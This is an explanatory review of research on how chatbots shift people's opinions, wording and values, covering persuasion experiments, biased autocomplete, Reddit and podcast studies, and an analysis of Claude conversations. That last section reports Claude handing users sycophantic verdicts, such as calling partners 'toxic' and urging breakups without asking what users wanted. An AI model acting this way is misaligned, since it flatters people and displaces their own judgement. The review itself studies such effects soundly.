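In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards, people whose chatbot claimed to be from the other party and agreed with them had a smaller gap in warmth between the two parties than people whose chatbot claimed to be from their own party and agreed with them. That difference had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later. The only remaining effect was that people whose chatbot had disagreed with them as a member of their own party still thought their party's views were further from theirs. Participants' positions on the issue showed no detectable change at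 either point.

| Experiment | Outcome | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third of the effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy opinions, after talking with GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect left after one month |
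| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy opinions, after talking with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy opinions, after talking with a human | 7.3 points | No detectable effect after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donation from a £1 bonus, after talking with AI | 21 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
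| Kim and colleagues | Gap in warmth between the parties | 5.3 points smaller after meeting an agreeable opponent | No detectable effect after four weeks or more |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings on a nine-point scale | 0.5 points more lenient, 1.3 more severe | 0.7 points more lenient, 1.5 more severe after two weeks, before allowing for changes in the controls |

In the political persuasion studies, between a third and two fifths of the effect lasted a month, and about a seventh lasted for most of a year. These figures come from different models and populations, so they don't show how a single effect fades over time. The longest follow-up wasn't preregistered, and the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But the follow-up had 2,782 participants, and an effect still detectable after so long is unlikely to come only from people telling researchers what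 they wanted to hear. Costello and colleagues couldn't measure how long the effect of their chatbots' false claims would have lasted, because they corrected the claims immediately, after which belief fell below its starting level.

The fading also depends on people having only one conversation. Suppose each conversation moves someone by *d* points, and a fraction *r* of their accumulated shift survives until the next. Just before each new conversation, the shift would settle at

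$$s = \frac{r\,d}{1-r}$$

If each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift lasts from one month to the next, monthly conversations would keep them about 6.7 points from where they began. If the conversations came every ten months and 14 per cent of the shift lasted until the next one, they would stay 1.6 points away. This simple calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

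### Why a paid study overstates reach

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A paid study guarantees that people receive the message, but a political campaign has to find people willing to talk with its chatbot.

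Suppose a party sends a million voters a link to a chatbot and one in a hundred has a proper conversation with it. If each of those 10,000 moves 10 points, the average shift across the million is 0.1 points. If 40 per cent of that shift lasts a month, 0.04 points remain. The response rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a large effect on participants can be a tiny effect on a population.

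Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots persuaded the people they reached about as well as real campaign advertisements did. AEI's account of the voter study gave chatbots a fourfold advantage, but the two studies used different conversations and advertisements. In simulations that included the cost of reaching voters, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Chen and colleagues still concluded that persuasion by chatbots wasn't yet a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk with chatbots.

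People seem fairly willing to continue a conversation once it has started. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. It is less clear how knowing about an experiment affects participants. Nature Asia notes that people in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which could have put them on guard. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* suggests the opposite for Chen and colleagues' work, where the chatbot may have seemed more neutral because it was part of a scientific study. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant.

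Finding an audience is a much bigger problem for a campaign's chatbot than for a general-purpose one. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to.

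## Do ordinary answers and writing help change opinions too?

Most people who open a chatbot want information or help with writing, and the chatbot has no instruction to change their minds. But it chooses which facts to include and which words to suggest. Several research teams have tested whether those choices affect people's opinions.

### Reading a summary

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote with either no political instruction or a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually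 accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Opinions averaged 3.47 among people who read Wikipedia and 3.57 among those who read GPT-4o's default summaries. The difference is 2.5 per cent of the scale's length, or 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 among people who read deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 among those who read deliberately conservative ones. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

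The default result calls for caution. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis also found moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which fits poorly with the overall shift. The default instruction also told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. Summaries written with a plainer instruction had the same liberal framing, but participants didn't read them.

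The choice of events probably mattered too. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that the researchers picked events few people know about, and that Karell would have expected no effect from summaries of the September 11 attacks. Someone who remembers the attacks has an anchor, which is something other than AI that holds a view in place, such as experience, family or other media. Few people have one for the Seattle strike. Views about duty to a parent usually have strong anchors, so a summary might affect them less. But people often ask a chatbot about a subject because it is new to them.

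### Writing with suggestions

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) studied a more active kind of help, in which a program suggests how to continue a sentence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 as they typed, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

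The researchers set the suggestions to favour testing. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions had more effect than the list, so exposure to the arguments can't account for the whole shift. About 30 per cent of people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too.

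In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task to track how each person changed. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, on four topics. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the researchers made them lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the program completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. Attitudes moved towards the suggestions whether these leaned left or right, while the control group's attitudes did not change.

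UNN presents the results as evidence about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with a bias the researchers chose. The experiments show how much a one-sided writing assistant can change opinions, but they don't measure how one-sided ordinary assistants are. A default assistant with a slight lean would presumably have a smaller effect.

It isn't clear why writing with suggestions has this effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their attitudes to match what they had written, or infer their attitudes from it. Alternatively, the suggested arguments might come to mind more easily afterwards. The explanations based on what people wrote don't easily account for those who accepted no suggestions, unless reading the suggestions also changed the sentences they typed themselves. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) notes that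 the forerunner of this study, a co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, left the same question open.

Suggestions can also affect decisions. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who Gets Hired, Paid and Liked* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote about job candidates named Jennifer and John with an AI assistant's help. When the suggestions were neutral, or described Jennifer in stereotypically warm terms, the evaluators offered her significantly less money than John. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, the gap largely disappeared. Many people would welcome that change, but it resulted from the assistant's suggested wording, as did the shifts in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments.

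### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot often look elsewhere for the same information. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), and the other two served as a control. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after the research.

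In both groups, research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 on the statistical model's own scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so they found no difference but didn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

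The experiment also measured political opinions, which matter more for the loop than factual knowledge. People came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones on the topics they had researched, compared with the topics they hadn't. This effect was 0.23 on the model's scale. There was no sign that using a chatbot moved opinions further than using search, as the estimated difference between the two groups was again only 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.16).

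So the measured influence of AI depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | What the difference captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's summary with Wikipedia's (Shu and colleagues) | Any difference in framing between the two texts | 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale |
| Writing with suggestions and writing unaided (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The arguments plus the effect of writing with them | Nearly half a point towards the suggestions |
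| Writing with suggestions and reading a list first (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Mainly the effect of writing with the suggestions | A larger shift with suggestions |
| Researched and unresearched topics (Luettgau and colleagues) | Everything people picked up from research, by either method | More progressive opinions |
| Chatbot and search engine (Luettgau and colleagues) | What a chatbot adds to ordinary research | No detectable difference |

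Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about care homes, and reading almost anything about them would make her slightly more willing to consider one for her father. That whole change would count as the chatbot's effect if she were compared with people who read nothing, but not if she were compared with people who used a search engine. The right comparison depends on what she would have done without a chatbot, and none of these experiments covers the case where she would have asked her aunt.

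Search is also becoming a less useful comparison. Luettgau and colleagues point out that many search engines now show AI-written summaries and that newer chatbots search the web themselves, so the two groups in a future experiment could read much the same text.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary version did. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the main outcome was belief in true and false statements, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the large effects of chatbots that argue for an assigned position.

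People's own reports don't settle whether a chatbot has influenced them. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 voters just after the 2024 UK general election, and estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. Of those who had sought political information this way, 47 per cent thought the chatbot had influenced their perspective, and they mostly described the influence as liberal. But in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, most participants said the biased suggestions had not influenced their thinking, and about three-quarters called them reasonable and balanced.

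### Why warnings sometimes fail

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. A warning worked much better in a preprint by Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds.

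Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). That figure averages the percentage reductions across topics and persuasive strategies. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the raw differences instead, the reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change in the groups without a warning. By either measure, a few sentences of warning made a clear difference, and they didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

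The results probably differ partly because people can argue with a chatbot but not with an autocomplete suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct people's economic misconceptions and found that their strongest warning of political bias reduced belief change by 28 per cent. In the transcripts, people who received this warning wrote more and argued back more. Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told AIhub that writing with such suggestions feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

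The wording of a warning may matter too. Science News compares the disclaimer in the writing experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't mention manipulation. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a mild notice that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts. It protected people significantly less than a warning that the model was biased against their own party. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. People may therefore not need to know the direction of a bias if they know that someone might be trying to manipulate them.

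These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in both the task and the warning. Testing Orchinik and Rand's wording on people who write with biased suggestions would help.

Testing warnings on ordinary answers would also help, since nobody has told the chatbot to persuade in those cases and a warning about hidden motives could mislead people. Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, among people who strongly believed a misconception, 34 per cent of the control group abandoned it after the conversation, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen the strongest warning.

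### Whether small shifts add up

A shift of a tenth of a point hardly matters if it happens once, but people use chatbots repeatedly. The earlier calculation for repeated persuasion assumed that every conversation moves someone by the same number of points, but a chatbot that simply answers from its own position would have less effect as the user's view got closer to that position.

Take the sister from the earlier example, who is at 8 on a scale where 10 means that duty to a parent comes first. Her chatbot's answers are at 3, a gap of 5 points. Suppose each relevant conversation moves her a fraction *a* of the remaining distance towards the chatbot, and that, as before, a fraction *r* of her total shift survives until the next one, because her family and experience pull her back towards 8. If her shift after one conversation is *y*, only *ry* is left when the next begins. The remaining distance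 is then *g* − *ry*, where *g* is the original gap, and the new conversation adds *a*(*g* − *ry*). Her position settles when each conversation replaces exactly what she has lost since the last one, which gives

$$y = \frac{a\,g}{1 - r(1-a)}$$

If each conversation moves her a tenth of the remaining distance, this is where she ends up:

| Share of the shift that survives between conversations | Her position after a conversation, in the long run |
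|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 40 per cent | 7.2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.4 |
| All of it | 3.0 |

If the effect of each conversation fades completely before the next, a thousand conversations shift a user's opinion no more than one does, but if the effects never fade, she eventually adopts the chatbot's position, however small each shift is.

Frequent use makes a large difference even when shifts fade. If a shift fades at a steady rate and 40 per cent of it remains after a month, as in some of the political persuasion experiments, then 97 per cent remains after a day. A sister who had such a conversation every day would settle at about 4.1. This is an extreme case, since few people discuss their duty to their parents daily.

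Opinion shifts may not fade at a steady rate either. If 40 per cent of a shift remained after each month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found about a seventh of the original effect after five to ten months. The figures come from different experiments, but they would be consistent if most of a shift fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. That lasting part could build up even in someone who consults a chatbot only occasionally.

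The direct evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from single conversations. Kim and colleagues found no lasting effect on warmth between the parties, and they note that earlier experiments often stopped checking after two weeks. Teng and colleagues reported effects that lasted two weeks, though this remains uncertain. They contrast this with research on conformity between humans, where the effects typically fade within about three days, and call for studies over months or years.

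Repeatedly seeing an AI's answers can have a cumulative effect within a single session. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Each time, they saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased. But people have little to base a quick impression of a stranger's face on, and the experiment doesn't show whether values shift in the same way over months of ordinary use.

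No trial appears to have followed people through months of ordinary chatbot use and measured whether their values changed. Such a trial could test whether shifts in people's views accumulate or fade by measuring those views every few weeks and again after people stopped using the chatbot. Regular users would keep moving away from comparable non-users if the shifts accumulate, but if they fade quickly, the gap would soon stop growing and would close after use ended.

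## Have people's recorded words and views changed since chatbots arrived?

Without long trials, researchers have searched existing records for signs that chatbots are influencing people. Chat logs, forum comments and podcasts cover far more people than the experiments do, often over much longer periods. But people weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots, so each result is only as reliable as the researchers' estimate of what people would have written or said without them.

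### What people ask chatbots about

If chatbots narrow people's thinking, people may raise a narrower range of ideas in their own messages. Qiu and colleagues looked for this effect in 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In these conversations, 167,062 users talked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. A language model listed the concepts that came up in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "motherhood". The researchers arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with broad groups near the root and specific concepts at the tips. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

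Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes two concepts at random from people's messages and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Two concepts about abortion law would share a small branch, while abortion law and monastic life might have only the root in common. The score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |*T*<sub>uv</sub>| is the number in the smallest branch containing both concepts in a pair, and *E* is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are all identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts where every pair shared a branch of 100, the score would be 0.5.

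Over the year, value-laden concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. If talking with a chatbot were enough to narrow people's ideas, diversity should have fallen for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

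Many things can cause a gradual trend, so the researchers also looked at the dates when WildChat switched to a new model version. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another after it, then tests whether the slope changes suddenly where they meet. If diversity was falling by 1 point a month before a switch and by 3 points a month after it, the researchers would attribute the extra 2 points a month to the switch. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change smoothly and wouldn't suddenly change the slope on that date.

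They had enough data to test three switches, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three. The evidence is weakest for the later GPT-3.5 switch, where four of the six versions of the analysis showed no significant change.

A change in who was using the site could also produce a kink. Qiu and colleagues therefore also analysed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for user identity, time and conversation length, among other things. Estimated diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure, based on 181 users, was just short of significance (p = 0.07), and one of the other measures barely changed (p = 0.98).

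Even a reliable kink would show only that something changed when the new version arrived. A new version may handle some tasks better or refuse different requests, so people may bring different subjects to it without having changed their views.

The topics people raise are also a poor guide to what they believe, because the measure counts subjects and doesn't record the positions people take on them. Someone who spends a month asking for the best arguments on both sides of assisted dying would have a narrow range of concepts, though she may be thinking more openly than ever. Someone who asks about abortion, immigration and prayer would have a wide range, even if he takes his party's line on all three.

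The result is evidence of a feedback loop only if each new version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. Qiu and colleagues assume that new versions learned from updated human data and that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, but they don't trace any influenced writing or ratings into a later model. The earlier GPT-3.5 switch was to a version dated June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. That left little time for people's views to change, developers to collect what those people wrote, and a model to learn from it. The kinks could easily be a reaction to new software.

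### How people argue on Reddit

Public forum posts resemble the writing that developers collect for training more than private chats do. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers scored each comment from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by matching its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal, while "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" count as conservative.

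They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The second group would ideally be people whom ChatGPT didn't reach, but anyone on the forum could have used it after its release on 30 November 2022. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the forum with itself a year earlier:

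$$\text{effect} = (A_{2022} - B_{2022}) - (A_{2021} - B_{2021})$$

*B* is the average score in the three months before 30 November of that year, and *A* is the average in the three months after. Subtracting the earlier year's change removes seasonal patterns, such as a quiet period over Christmas. The result measures ChatGPT's effect only if, without ChatGPT, the score would have changed by the same amount in both years.

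On a scale two points long, liberal users' comments became 0.003 points more liberal, and conservative users' comments became more conservative by the same amount. Users whose earlier comments averaged out as neutral hardly changed. Because most comments score close to zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side.

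Meanwhile, the forum became slightly more polite. A model's estimate of the share of readers who would call a comment toxic fell by about 0.2 percentage points, from an average of around 17 per cent.

The ideological shift came mostly from less active users, meaning the 90% who commented least. Among liberals, the shift was about four times as large for less active users as for active ones. After ChatGPT's release, less active users also wrote longer comments with more predictable wording, both signs of AI help. Comments with stronger signs of AI help were more likely to side with whatever they were replying to.

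The text route could explain these findings. If people ask a sycophantic chatbot to draft their replies, mostly to posts they already agree with, the forum becomes more partisan even though nobody has changed their mind. Wang and colleagues say that their results describe what people posted, and that text alone can't show whether liberal users became more liberal.

It is also hard to know which comments involved AI. The researchers relied partly on an OpenAI detector that gave the average comment a 28.6 per cent chance of having been written by a human, although three of the four three-month periods in the study came before ChatGPT's release. They labelled the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of comments as AI-assisted, so many of those must have been written by people alone. Changes in the score over time are more informative than the labels, but they don't show how many people used a chatbot.

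The study's sorting of users could have produced the ideological result without any AI. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to 1 December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year.

Suppose a man's comments average −0.01 over the long run, but his only comment during the sorting period, in October 2021, happened to score −0.05. The study would classify him as liberal. In the comparison year, he would seem to move from −0.05 back to his usual −0.01, a shift of 0.04 towards the centre. In the ChatGPT year, he would average about −0.01 both before and after the release, because the sorting used neither period. Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.04, which looks as if ChatGPT had made him more liberal.

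This is regression to the mean, and it would also make conservatives appear to become more conservative. The effect would begin abruptly at the end of November, when the sorting period ended, and would be largest among people who rarely comment, because an average of a few comments is unreliable. The study found all of these patterns. Regression to the mean may not explain the whole result. Sorting people only by comments from before September 2021 would show how much of the result remains.

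Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with three false release dates, set one year, six months and three weeks early, and found no similar polarisation. These tests make it less likely that the forum was already polarising. They are weaker evidence against regression to the mean, because moving the date also changes how the periods overlap with the sorting. They also cannot rule out the effects of later events, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump on 19 December 2022.

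The fall in toxicity doesn't share the sorting problem, since the researchers sorted people by their politics, not by how toxic their comments were. The fall was clearer among active users and also appeared in comments the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adapted to a politer forum. People may also have become less hostile after the midterm elections of 8 November 2022. The campaign fell in the "before" months of the ChatGPT year, and the comparison year had no midterms.

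### How people speak

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation, as they can into a forum post. A revised version of the study covers episodes published up to April 2026.

The researchers first identified words typical of ChatGPT by asking several GPT models to polish texts written before its release and counting which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first, and the list also included "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous". They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which several people talked without a script. A classifier selected these episodes with about 90 per cent accuracy, using hesitations and similar signs of unscripted speech.

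To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, they used the synthetic control method. It builds a stand-in for the missing comparison by blending several things that the event shouldn't have affected, in this case words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The researchers chose the blend whose popularity had most closely followed that of "delve" before the release. The estimated effect in month *t* is the gap between the real word and the blend:

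$$\text{gap}_t = y_t - \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}$$

Here *y* is the share of episodes containing "delve", each *x* is the share containing one of the comparison words, and the weights *w* add up to 1. To check whether such a gap would often arise by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each comparison word as if it were the one affected. Very few showed a gap as unusual as the one for "delve" in science and technology podcasts (p = 0.01).

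| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the estimate | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Mixed sample of all kinds | 9% above | 35% below |

Speakers on sports podcasts used the word slightly less often than estimated in the first of these periods. The rise was therefore strongest where speakers were most likely to use ChatGPT or read text written with it.

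The rise extended beyond "delve", which makes it less likely that the word just came into fashion for unrelated reasons. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly became less common. The researchers found no similar rise when they tested 28 earlier starting dates whose follow-up periods ended before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that ChatGPT affected how podcasters speak, at least in English, although some may have picked up the words from AI-written articles or other speakers without using a chatbot.

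Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the chatbot's choice of word was random, the experiment shows that a short conversation can change how people speak, though the researchers followed them for only a few minutes.

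We can learn little about values from either result. Someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" hasn't changed her mind about anything, and she has almost no reason to stick with either word.

The later fall in "delve" also shows that speakers can easily drop such a habit. The fall began around mid-2024, when newer models were using the word less and people had started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. In the mixed sample, "delve" ended up much further below the estimate than it had been above it, so people who had never adopted it may have begun to avoid it. The estimate may also have become less accurate by 2026, because the researchers had fitted its blend of comparison words to data from before ChatGPT's release. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

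A study of values would have to measure the views speakers express as well as the words they choose. For example, it could track how often podcast guests describe caring for a parent as a duty or as a burden, and whether they shift towards the description that models favour. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether ways of thinking spread as vocabulary does. They argue that developers can no longer treat human language as independent of AI, and their evidence supports this for some vocabulary.

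### When people ask a chatbot what is right

Chatbot logs show value judgements more directly, because some users ask the chatbot for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

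The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued beforehand, so they mostly rated the potential for such distortion, not whether it happened. One Claude model filtered out conversations where distortion was hardly a concern, such as requests for help with code. A more capable one then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "none" means Claude helped the user clarify their own values. "Moderate" covers users who regularly treat Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. "Severe" means a user systematically hands over their moral judgement and might say they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

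The researchers never read individual conversations and worked from the ratings and from automated summaries of similar cases. These are the approximate rates that Anthropic gives in its own account of the study:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
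| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases involving value judgements each day. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

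In one common pattern, someone described a quarrel with a partner and asked who was right. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. The conversations resemble those that Cheng and colleagues staged in their sycophancy experiments, but these users sought advice for their own purposes.

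The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation moderate and Claude rated it severe, the two ratings would count as agreeing, even though moderate cases were about ten times as common as severe ones for value judgements.

The study also doesn't compare Claude with other sources of advice. A friend might call the partner toxic just as quickly, and some people may have moved such conversations from friends to Claude.

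Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, including some in which users adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, often when people regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

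That absence is weak evidence that nobody's values changed. The search could only find people who recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted a new value probably wouldn't regret it, so the method would miss the kind of change that matters most for the feedback loop. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person's priorities drifted over several months.

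A second sample covered a longer period, with more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't explain the whole trend.

But the people giving ratings may have changed. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will leave a thumbs down for broken code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations or tie the rise to any particular model.

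The ratings matter for the loop because developers can train on them. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

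Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that learns from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers during training. This one had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement about what was right, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly picked answers would have, so the preference model did little to discourage this behaviour on these prompts.

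## Why is AI influence hard to separate from other cultural causes?

The effect of AI on people's values is the difference between the values they hold now and those they would hold if chatbots had never existed. Surveys can measure people's present values, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, the values they would hold without AI. Researchers usually substitute the change in values among people the suspected cause didn't reach.

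Researchers can't easily isolate AI's influence because there is no comparable group of people whom chatbots haven't reached. Almost anyone could open a free ChatGPT account soon after its release, as Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) note in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. China, Russia and North Korea were early exceptions because they banned it, but they make poor comparisons because their governments and media are very different, and Chinese companies make their own chatbots. In countries with access, people who have never used a chatbot still read emails, articles and advertisements that others wrote with one.

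### People choose whether to use AI

Chatbot users and non-users probably differed before chatbots arrived, so a difference in their values now may not be due to chatbots. Research on television has the same problem. In 2000, 37.5 per cent of people who watched Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 per cent of those who didn't watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that Republicans may have chosen the channel, or the channel may have persuaded viewers to become Republicans.

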